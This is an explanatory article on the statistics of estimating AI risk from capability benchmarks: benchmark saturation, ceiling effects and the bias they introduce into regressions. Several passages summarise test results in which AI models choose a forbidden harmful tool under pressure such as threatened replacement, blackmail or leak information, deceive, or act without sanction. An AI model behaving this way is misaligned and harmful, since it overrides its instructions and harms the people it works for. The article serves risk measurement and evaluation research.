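# Benchmark Saturation and Ceiling Effects When AI Risk Is Regressed on Capability

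## Why AI risk is estimated as a function of capability

Researchers often estimate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by regression. They measure how often each of a set of AI models misbehaves in tests and how capable each one is, then fit a line relating misbehavior to capability. The capability figures usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. Every benchmark has a highest attainable score, its ceiling, and the strongest models tend to reach it within months or a few years. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between the best models. A regression that depends on a saturated benchmark has poor information about the newest models, which are usually the ones people want the regression for.

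### Risk parameters

A risk parameter is a number in a risk model that represents how often, or how badly, something goes wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, 2025) treats risk as the frequency of the events that start a harmful sequence, multiplied by the probability that the sequence runs to its end and by the size of the harm. For cyber attacks, it breaks this down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. An AI model may change any of these parameters.

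Other risk parameters describe the AI model's own conduct, such as the probability that it takes a forbidden action in a test scenario. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) contains 5,874 tasks in which a model acting as an agent can reach its goal with a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions warn against the harmful tool, but the safe tool keeps returning errors, and messages about deadlines, money or the agent's own replacement put the model under growing pressure. The risk parameter is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point. Across 12 models, it ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This share depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the harmful tool in 3.7% of scenarios without pressure and in 77.8% with it.

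### Borrowing strength from earlier models

A new model has very little safety data of its own. Murray and colleagues point to a general shortage of data on realised harm attributable to AI systems. Tests provide limited evidence because the worrying behaviour is rare. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) typically saw no misbehaviour in the test environments they first built for *Propensity Inference* at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and had to modify the environments until some appeared. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 test runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Two failures in 100 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere between roughly 0.2% and 7%.

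Analysts therefore borrow strength from earlier models, which means that they use the pattern across many models to sharpen the estimate for one. For this they need a quantity that exists for old and new models alike and that has some plausible connection with risk. Capability scores fit, since developers and independent testers publish them soon after a model appears. (Murray and colleagues map benchmark scores to risk parameters partly so that their estimates carry over to later models.)

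Risk could rise or fall with capability. A more capable model may be better at finding a harmful shortcut, or better at seeing why it should avoid it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports both patterns. In the gpt-oss family, the 120-billion-parameter model behaved unsafely in 12.5% of cases where the 20-billion-parameter model had been safe. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and the reverse happened in 1.2%.

 

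### The basic regression

A straight line fitted to probabilities can run below 0% or above 100%. Analysts avoid this by fitting the line to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. If p is the probability of an event, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has about −2.9 and 95% has about +2.9.

Järviniemi and colleagues give a second reason for using the log-odds scale. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first is a far larger relative change. In log-odds, the steps from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are about equal, since each roughly doubles the odds.

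The basic risk regression is then

logit(pᵢ) = a + b × Cᵢ

Here i labels an AI model, pᵢ is its risk parameter, and Cᵢ is its capability covariate, the capability measure used as the explanatory variable. The intercept a is the log-odds of misbehaviour when capability is zero. The risk slope b is the change in log-odds per unit of capability.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fit on some capability index gives a = −10 and b = 0.05.

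| Capability | Log-odds | Probability of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 140 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 160 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 180 | −1 | 26.9% |

Each 20-point increase in capability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The intercept means little by itself, because no model in the data has a capability near zero.

Real models scatter around the regression line, and the amount of scatter determines how much weight the line should get when estimating a new model's risk. For example, a new model with a capability score of 140 might fail in two of 100 runs. Its own data give an estimate of 2%, while the line predicts 4.7%. If earlier models typically lie about 0.8 log-odds units from the line, weighting the two estimates by their precision gives about 2.9%. This calculation treats the score of 140 as exact, so an error in the score carries over into the risk estimate.

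### What stands in for capability

The simplest covariate is the score on a single benchmark. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A composite index combines several benchmarks, so it depends less on the quirks of any one. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) average standardised scores on GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They caution that this average covers static knowledge but not planning or tool use. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many more benchmarks.

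A third option is task length. The non-profit METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI applied the method to cyber tasks and found that this length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Analysts commonly take the logarithm of task length so that each doubling counts as an equal step. Task length has no natural maximum, but estimates become unreliable near the length of the longest task in the test suite.

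All of these are proxies for latent capability, an unobserved quantity that researchers estimate by fitting a statistical model to scores on many tests. They usually assume that a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as latent capability rises, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. On a standard S-shaped curve, equal steps in capability raise the score from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, 95% and 98%, so the first step adds 23 points and the last adds three. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a logistic curve to connect latent capabilities with benchmark scores, and allows a model's size to influence its capabilities without fully determining them.

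### What published studies have found

Wherever researchers have compared misbehaviour with capability, the relation has been weak or has varied with the test. Wang and colleagues placed models in fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded 100 decisions per model. Among 21 models released in 2024–25, the rank correlation between capability and avoiding these acts was −0.44 (95% interval −0.85 to +0.09), so the more capable models tended to behave worse. When 19 more models were included, the correlation shrank to −0.16 (−0.54 to +0.22). Both intervals include zero, so it remains unclear whether more capable models behave better or worse.

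Sehwag and colleagues compared their propensity scores with ratings from LMArena, a site where users vote between pairs of answers, and found a correlation of about 0.10. Little can be concluded from this because the sample was only twelve models, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to +0.6 by the usual approximation. AISI found that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks on their safeguards (R² = 0.097). It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

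Averages of this kind can hide opposite trends. *DecepEval* (2026) reports that stronger models generally deceived less under inducement in tool-use tasks but tended weakly to deceive more in coding. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the smallest model caused damage in seven of 20 tasks, while each of the four most capable models did so in only one. The same paper notes that capability is confounded with model family, training data and alignment method, so the pattern does not show that capability reduces danger.

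Järviniemi and colleagues come closer to the regression above. They collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 environments and fitted logistic regressions of unsanctioned action on 12 features of the environment. They then compared models by capability quartile. The influence of strategic features as a whole, such as a threat to replace the AI, did not change as capability rose. They found some evidence that more capable models reacted more strongly to conflicts between their goals and those of humans, though this varied substantially between models.

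### What the regression has to do at the frontier

Regressing risk on capability can be useful even when the two are only weakly related on average, but a weaker relation requires a better measure of capability. Analysts can use the regression to make a provisional estimate of the newest model's risk before its safety tests are complete. If a new model misbehaves more than its predecessor, they can also check whether the increase matches what they would expect from its greater capability.

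The regression can also test whether something besides capability matters. The analyst adds a term for, say, the developer or a training method, and looks at the difference that remains between equally capable models. This test addresses a concern raised in *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), which argued that apparent progress in safety can be progress in general capability. Wang and colleagues found large differences at similar capability scores: o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. The comparison requires models that are closely matched in capability, but two models with nearly equal scores near a ceiling may differ a good deal. The analyst could then credit the developer with a difference that capability explains.

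No published regression of misbehaviour on capability appears to correct for a ceiling in the capability covariate. Researchers have dealt with ceilings in the outcome measure. When Wang and colleagues tested resistance to a single jailbreak prompt, a text designed to defeat a model's safeguards, 11 of 22 models refused every request. The researchers then averaged scores over three prompts, which left no model at the ceiling. The resistance score's capability-adjusted correlation with a separate test of harmful compliance rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

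## How a benchmark stops telling strong models apart

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares the five best coding models of early 2026 on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, their scores were within 1.3 percentage points of one another. On GPQA, their scores spanned 9.1 points. With 500 problems and scores near 80%, equally good models often differ by two or three points by chance. A risk regression that uses SWE-bench Verified as its capability covariate would therefore treat the five models as about equally capable, while one that uses GPQA would not.

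### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. This is stricter than common usage, in which "saturated" can mean that models match humans or that scores are near 100%. The definition leaves out human performance because two models can both beat the human average and still differ measurably from each other.

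A benchmark has stagnated if the top models are tied but well short of the ceiling. For example, the five best models on LiveBench, whose developers regularly refresh its questions, scored within 1.09 points of one another, at about 79%. Such a tie may come from a weakness that current models share or from noise in the test, and a new training method may break the tie.

An analyst loses information about the best models whether a benchmark has stagnated or saturated. The next generation of models may spread out again on a stagnated benchmark, but a saturated one has no room left for them to do so. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation need not be bad news, since on a sound benchmark it may mean that models have mastered the task. Even then, the benchmark can't be used to rank those models.

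### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues express the statistical tie as a number between 0 and 1. They calculate it from the scores of the five best models, s₁ (the best) to s₅, and the number of questions, n.

1. Take the square root of n as the effective test size, m.
2. Compute the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth model: √(s₁(1−s₁)/m + s₅(1−s₅)/m).
3. Divide the gap, s₁ − s₅, by this standard error. The result is the normalised range, R.
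4. The saturation index is exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. The paper calls values from 0.7 to 0.9 high and anything above that very high. The first step uses the square root of n as a practical compromise, because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If the formula used n itself, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated.

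On an invented leaderboard for a 400-question benchmark, the five best models score 96%, 95%, 94.5%, 93% and 92%. The effective test size is 20, so the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models is √(0.96 × 0.04/20 + 0.92 × 0.08/20), or about 7.5 percentage points. Dividing the four-point gap by this error gives a normalised range of 0.53. The index is then 0.75, which counts as high saturation.

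That verdict depends heavily on the square root, as the same leaderboard shows under other choices of test size.

| Effective test size | Standard error of the gap | Normalised range | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 33.5 points | 0.12 | 0.99 | very high |
| 20 (square root of 400) | 7.5 points | 0.53 | 0.75 | high |
| 400 (all questions) | 1.7 points | 2.39 | 0.003 | very low |

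An ordinary significance test, which uses all 400 questions, would separate the first model from the fifth because the gap between them exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The index can therefore label a benchmark as highly saturated even when the benchmark still distinguishes between its top models. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root with the full test size, only 18.3% of benchmarks kept their label, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). This makes the index better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

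Another weakness is that Akhtar and colleagues had no independent measure of the ceiling, so they used the best observed score. This puts the best model at the ceiling by construction, so the index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has stagnated by the paper's own definition, yet its index is 0.99. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, is saturated by that definition, with the top five models scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%, and its index is 0.92.

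An observed ceiling can also move. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, once estimated how much of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the models then available could solve. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. After pooling every run of every model it had on file, Epoch AI concluded that the share of problems solved in at least one run would probably level off below 70%. Later models went far beyond that, partly because they were better and partly because Epoch AI had since repaired faulty problems.

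### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 with very high saturation. That share, about half, is rough because the saturation labels depend heavily on the formula, and it includes benchmarks that have only stagnated.

In a joint regression on the benchmarks' properties, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age alone has a modest effect. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The effect of test size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index, even if the scores are identical. Larger tests do detect smaller differences, but we can't infer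 from this association how much longer a larger benchmark will last.

Developers sometimes keep test questions private to keep models from being trained on them. Akhtar and colleagues detected no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true share among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%, so secrecy could still have a large benefit. They also found no meaningful difference between the 28 multiple-choice benchmarks and the 31 that ask for free answers, a more reliable comparison because both groups are larger. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

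### How the S-shaped curve compresses high scores

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the S-shaped curve behind its Capabilities Index as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability on the index, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which the expected score is 50%), and α is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the score rises around that point. For ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 and a discrimination of 0.21. The table applies this curve to an imaginary test of 200 questions.

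| Capability | Expected score | Expected wrong answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 48% | 104 |
| 150 | 72% | 55 |
| 155 | 88% | 24 |
| 160 | 95.5% | 9 |
| 165 | 98.4% | 3 |
| 170 | 99.4% | 1 |

Each row is five index points above the last. The step from 145 to 150 raises the score by about 24 percentage points, or 49 more right answers, while the step from 165 to 170 raises it by one percentage point, or two more. If each question is an independent trial, a model at 145 has less than one chance in a million of matching a model at 150, but a model at 165 will match or beat a model at 170 more than one time in five.

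Epoch AI notes that when scores are close to 0% or 100%, a wide range of index values corresponds to nearly the same score. A benchmark therefore separates models only within a band of capability, and its discrimination determines the band's width. On ARC-AGI, the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a discrimination of 0.08, the same rise takes about 35 points. WeirdML will stay useful over a longer stretch of progress, but it needs more questions, or less noisy ones, to separate models of similar capability.

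### The standard error of a high score

The loss of information has a simple formula. Suppose a model answers n independent questions and gets a share s of them right. The standard error of s is √(s(1−s)/n). This shrinks as s approaches 100%, which makes high scores look precise. But capability is a straight line on the log-odds scale, so the relevant error is the error in logit(s). Near a given score, a small change in s changes the logit by 1/(s(1−s)) times as much. Multiplying the standard error by this factor gives

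standard error of logit(s) = 1 / √(n × s(1−s))

As s approaches 100%, the denominator goes to zero and the error grows without limit. With 200 questions, it behaves as follows.

| Score | Standard error in logits | In index points on the ARC-AGI curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| 88% | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 98.2% | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| 99.3% | 0.85 | 4.0 |

The last column is the error in logits divided by the discrimination of 0.21. For a model scoring 99.3%, a 95% interval would span roughly 16 index points. To measure that model as precisely as 200 questions measure one at 88%, a tester would need about 3,000 questions of the same kind. These figures include only the random error from using a finite set of questions. Scores also vary between runs, prompts and grading methods, so the real errors are larger.

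Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit this kind of statistical model, picks the capability that makes the observed score most probable. When a model gets a perfect score, no finite estimate exists. If the model has probability s of answering any one question correctly, it has probability s²⁰⁰ of answering all 200 correctly. This probability keeps rising as s approaches 100%, and on the S-shaped curve s reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so a higher capability always fits better than any finite value.

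The result still sets a lower limit. A model with a true score below about 98.5% would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 200 right. On the ARC-AGI curve, that puts the model's capability at 165 or more, with no upper limit.

Analysts often enter a finite value by hand for a perfect score because their software requires one. Epoch AI replaces any score above 99.9% with 99.9% before fitting, because its statistical model cannot fit a score of exactly 100%. On the ARC-AGI curve alone, 99.9% corresponds to a capability of 178, while a cap of 99.99% would have given 189. The choice of cap does more harm when an analyst uses one benchmark as the covariate than it does in Epoch AI's index, which draws on many benchmarks and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

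### Ceilings below 100%

On many benchmarks, the ceiling is below a perfect score because some questions have wrong answer keys or tests that reject correct work.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that requires one particular way of writing the solution. One such test imports a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless it uses that name. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.

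If a solver without inside knowledge fails all 82 flawed problems and passes all the others, it scores 418 out of 500, or about 84%. This figure is rough because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, which may also contain faults, and some of the 82 may be very hard rather than impossible. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The top models appeared tied about 19 points below 100%, but with a ceiling near 84%, the benchmark was close to saturated.

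An unnoticed ceiling compresses measured differences in capability long before scores look high. Suppose 83.6% of the problems are sound and models get no credit on the rest. A model that solves 95% of the sound problems scores 79.4%, and one that solves 98% scores 81.9%. The two models are 0.95 logits apart on the sound problems, but only 0.16 apart on the raw scores, about a sixth of the true difference. The standard-error formula doesn't reveal this compression, because it gives only 0.11 at these scores.

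FrontierMath had errors on a similar scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected set in June after a full human review. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If none of those 19 could have been answered correctly, the ceiling of the original Tier 4 would have been 62%. The true ceiling was probably higher, since not every error makes a problem unsolvable.

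Grading errors can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a grader error on one problem, discovered in January 2026. When Epoch AI regraded the old answers, it found that five versions of OpenAI's models had solved the problem. Marking correct answers wrong affects only models that can find them, so it lowers the top scores and leaves weaker models' scores unchanged.

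Some tasks may have a ceiling that no correction can remove. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. Arithmetic has a ceiling of 100% because the question determines the answer, while creative writing has a lower one because what counts as good depends partly on the reader. Majumdar applied the saturation index to several kinds of benchmarks and found that most writing benchmarks were highly saturated with top scores well below the maximum, while the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the index takes the best observed score as the ceiling. Writing benchmarks would therefore look the same if today's models had only stagnated on them.

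### Scores above the honest ceiling

Training on test questions can raise a model's score above what a solver that hadn't seen them would reach. The SWE-bench problems come from public code repositories, which many developers use as training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software, which could only have come from training.

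OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some tasks. Solving every sound problem would give a model a score of about 84%. If the 31 nearly impossible tasks are among the 82 flawed ones, solving those too would raise the score to about 90%. Scores between 84% and 90% would then reflect exposure to the benchmark more than skill. This is worse for a risk regression than a plain ceiling, where models with equal scores are at least correctly recorded as tied, because the covariate would rank models by what was in their training data.

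Testers can look for this problem by comparing a model's scores on questions whose solutions its developer has with its scores on questions whose solutions the developer lacks. FrontierMath allows this check because OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has only part of the material. In Tiers 1–3 it has all 290 problems but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4 it has 28 of the original 48 private problems, with their solutions, and has not seen the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results give no clear sign that access inflated the scores, but 48 problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect in Tier 4, and the comparison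 in Tiers 1–3 can show only the effect of having the solutions.

A replacement benchmark can have the same defects. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 public tasks, according to the site NeuronFeed.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

A benchmark can now go from very hard to saturated in little more than a year. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the corrected problem set. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the model then solved the one problem no AI had solved, and that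 Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The last jump somewhat overstates the progress, because earlier models were tested on a version with faulty problems. The final score is also imprecise because it is based on only 41 problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43, but two are public and do not count. A score of 97.6% therefore means 40 correct answers, with a standard error of about one logit and a 95% interval for the true score of 87% to 99.9%.

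Earlier benchmarks lasted longer. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a set of grade-school problems on which an OpenAI model scored 55% five years ago, slightly below a group of children aged nine to 12. OpenAI's best model did not master the set until 2023, about two years later, even though the starting score was much higher than the first models' scores on Tier 4.

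The newest benchmarks are also approaching saturation. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When it was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated therefore depends on the harness, and mixing scores from the two would introduce differences unrelated to the models.

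Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, had a saturation index of only 0.22 in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, and 11.4 points separated the first and fifth models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the method behind a widely quoted composite index, already lists the exam as a legacy evaluation, together with GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. A smaller selection called HLE-Diamond has replaced the exam.

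Epoch AI's index can be used to roughly estimate how long a benchmark stays informative. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained about 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier goes from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about 11 months and on WeirdML in two and a half years. A risk regression usually needs models released over more than 11 months to have enough data points. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the oldest of those models would score near zero and the newest near the ceiling, so only about one year of releases would show how risk changes with capability.

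## How a ceiling distorts the estimated effect of capability on risk

If an analyst treats the ceiling as the true capability of every model that reaches it, the fitted risk slope is usually too steep, yet the risk estimates for the strongest models are too low. The theory behind this comes from economics and biostatistics, where the capped variable is typically an income or a health score.

### Why the slope comes out too steep

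Let X be a model's true capability, c the ceiling and W the recorded capability. Then

W = min(X, c)

W equals X below the ceiling, but at the ceiling the analyst knows only that X is at least c. W is therefore a censored covariate, like income in a survey whose highest answer is "$100,000 and above".

Suppose the log-odds of misbehaviour, Y, follow a straight line in true capability, Y = a + bX + u, where u is scatter unrelated to capability. Split true capability into the recorded part and a hidden excess, D = X − W, which is zero for every model at or below the ceiling. The line becomes Y = a + bW + bD + u. An analyst who regresses Y on W alone leaves out D. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances from the line, then gives

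fitted slope = b × (1 + Cov(D, W)/Var(W))

Var(W) is the variance of W. Cov(D, W) is the covariance of D and W, which is positive when they tend to rise together. By definition, it is the mean of D × W minus the product of the two means. Since W equals c whenever D is above zero, the mean of D × W is c times the mean of D. Therefore

Cov(D, W) = mean(D) × (c − mean(W))

Both factors are positive as long as at least one model lies above the ceiling and at least one below it. The fitted slope is therefore larger than b. If risk falls with capability, b is negative, and the same multiplier makes the fitted line fall too steeply.

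Rigobon and Stoker (2003) prove this result in *Censored Regressors and Expansion Bias* and call the error expansion bias. On a scatterplot of risk against capability, the cap moves the strongest models left, onto the ceiling, but leaves their risk unchanged, so the line must rise more steeply to fit them.

### Eleven models and a ceiling of seven

Suppose eleven hypothetical models have true capabilities (X) of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and their log-odds of misbehaviour are exactly −5 + 0.3X. The benchmark's maximum score is 7, so the models at 8, 9 and 10 all score 7, which understates their capabilities by 1, 2 and 3.

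The mean excess is 6/11, or 0.545, and the mean recorded capability is 49/11, or 4.45. The covariance of the excess with W is 0.545 × (7 − 4.45), or 1.39, and the variance of W is 6.25. Their ratio is 0.222, so the fitted slope is 0.3 × 1.222 = 0.367 and the fitted line is −5.13 + 0.367W.

| True capability | Recorded capability | True risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
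| 3 | 3 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 6 | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 7 | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 7 | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| 9 | 7 | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 7 | 11.9% | 7.1% |
| 13 (a later model) | 7 | 25.0% | 7.1% |

Every model at the ceiling gets the same risk estimate of about 7.1%. That is too high for the model whose true capability is 7 and too low for the most capable one. A later model with a capability of 13 would also score 7 and get the same estimate, which is less than a third of its true risk.

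The steep slope also causes error when a better measurement of capability becomes available. If a harder test places the later model at 13 on the same scale, and the analyst puts that number into the old regression line, the estimated risk becomes 41%. The same regression can therefore understate a new model's risk by a factor of three or overstate it by more than half, depending on which capability figure the analyst uses.

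These numbers come from least squares on the log-odds. A logistic regression fitted to the true rates gives more weight to the riskier models, which are at the ceiling. Its slope is about 0.41, and its estimate at the ceiling is about 7.9%.

Lower ceilings make both errors worse.

| Ceiling | Models recorded at the ceiling | Fitted slope | Estimated risk at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.300 | 11.9% (best model) |
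| 9 | 2 | 0.312 | 9.8% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.334 | 8.3% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.367 | 7.1% |
| 6 | 5 | 0.413 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.478 | 5.5% |

A ceiling that affects only the top one or two models hardly changes the slope, but it lowers the risk estimate for the best model. The ceiling therefore becomes a problem for forecasting risk at the frontier well before it becomes a problem for estimating the slope.

Rigobon and Stoker calculated the bias from capping a normally distributed covariate. The bias grows roughly in proportion to the share of capped observations until that share reaches about 30%, and faster after that. The estimated slope doubles only when at least 60% of observations are capped. The capped share is likely to be well below that in a set of AI models released over several years, so slope errors of 10% to 30% are more plausible than a doubling. The error could be much larger in a sample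 restricted to recent models.

A ceiling can make the slope steeper while weakening the correlation. When the scatter is unrelated to capability, the correlation between risk and recorded capability equals the correlation between risk and true capability multiplied by the correlation between true and recorded capability, which is below 1. In the eleven-model example, a perfect correlation drops to 0.97. Studies of AI misbehaviour tend to report correlations, and these are too weak if the benchmark had a ceiling.

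### Blaming the newest generation

A ceiling can also make an irrelevant variable look important when an analyst adds it to the regression.

Suppose an analyst adds to the eleven-model regression an indicator that equals 1 for the newest generation, the models with a true capability of 8 or more, and 0 for the rest. By construction, generation has no effect on risk. The eight older models lie exactly on the true line, which gives log-odds of −2.9 at a capability of 7. The three new models are recorded at 7 because of the ceiling, but their log-odds average −2.3. The indicator's estimated effect equals the gap of 0.6, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the new generation has 1.8 times the odds of misbehaving at equal capability.

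Nothing in the output warns of the mistake. The capability slope returns to its true value of 0.3, because the indicator in effect removes the three capped models from its estimation. The fit is nearly perfect, and the usual significance test gives the false effect a p-value of about 0.002. (The indicator happens to coincide here with a marker for models above the ceiling. Some analysts add such a marker on purpose, but Rigobon and Stoker (2007), in *Estimation with Censored Regressors*, show that this common practice does not correct the bias.)

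Any variable that is correlated with capability above the ceiling can pick up a false effect in this way. If one developer made the three strongest models, the regression would attribute some of their extra risk to the developer. If only those three models had a new form of safety training, the training would appear to increase risk even if it had no effect. Training that lowered the log-odds of misbehaviour by 0.6, almost halving the odds, would appear to do nothing.

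Austin and Brunner (2003), in *Type I Error Inflation in the Presence of a Ceiling Effect*, studied ceiling effects with health indices in mind, since many healthy people get the best possible value on them. They simulated data in which a second variable had no effect on the outcome, then tested that variable at the 5% level in an ordinary linear regression that controlled for the capped variable. The false-positive rate should have been 5%, but it approached 100% in large samples. This happens only if the second variable is correlated with the true value of the capped one.

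More data makes the problem worse because the bias stays the same while the standard error shrinks. Suppose the models in the generation example scatter around the true line by 0.8 log-odds units. The test would then find a false generation effect about 12% of the time with eleven models, roughly 35% with 40 models spread over the same capabilities, and close to 100% with 600. Comparisons of AI misbehaviour have mostly covered between a dozen and 40 models. If their capability measure has a ceiling like this one, their false-positive rate is well above the nominal 5%, though also well below 100%.

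Other simulations found the transferred error to be small. *Estimating linear regression models in the presence of a censored independent variable* (2004) reports substantial bias in the coefficient of the capped variable but only minor bias in that of a second variable. This is compatible with the high false-positive rates, since even a minor bias becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. The size of a generation or developer effect is therefore worth checking as well as its p-value.

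Correlation between the capped capability score and an uncapped predictor also changes the estimated capability slope. Rigobon and Stoker simulated a capped variable together with an uncapped one that had its own effect on the outcome, and varied the share of capped observations and the correlation between the two variables.

| Share capped | Error in the capped variable's slope, no correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
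|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.8% | +0.7% | −0.4% |
| 20% | +14.5% | +12.7% | −10.3% |
| 40% | +32.2% | +27.2% | −21.4% |
| 60% | +65.9% | +54.2% | −25.6% |

When the two variables have a correlation of 0.9, the uncapped variable predicts how far true values exceed the ceiling better than the capped variable does. The regression therefore attributes part of the capped variable's effect to the uncapped one, and the capped variable's slope becomes too flat. An analyst studying AI risk could easily reach such a correlation by adding release date or training compute to the regression, since both tend to rise with capability. The estimated effect of the added variable would then include some of the effect of capability.

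### Noisy scores

Random error in the covariate can also produce false effects. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, treat ordinary noise as the standard kind of measurement error and a ceiling as an unusual kind. They generated 75 million data sets under 7,500 combinations of sample size, correlation, noise and other conditions. The false-positive rate averaged about 38% for a test that should have had a rate of 5%.

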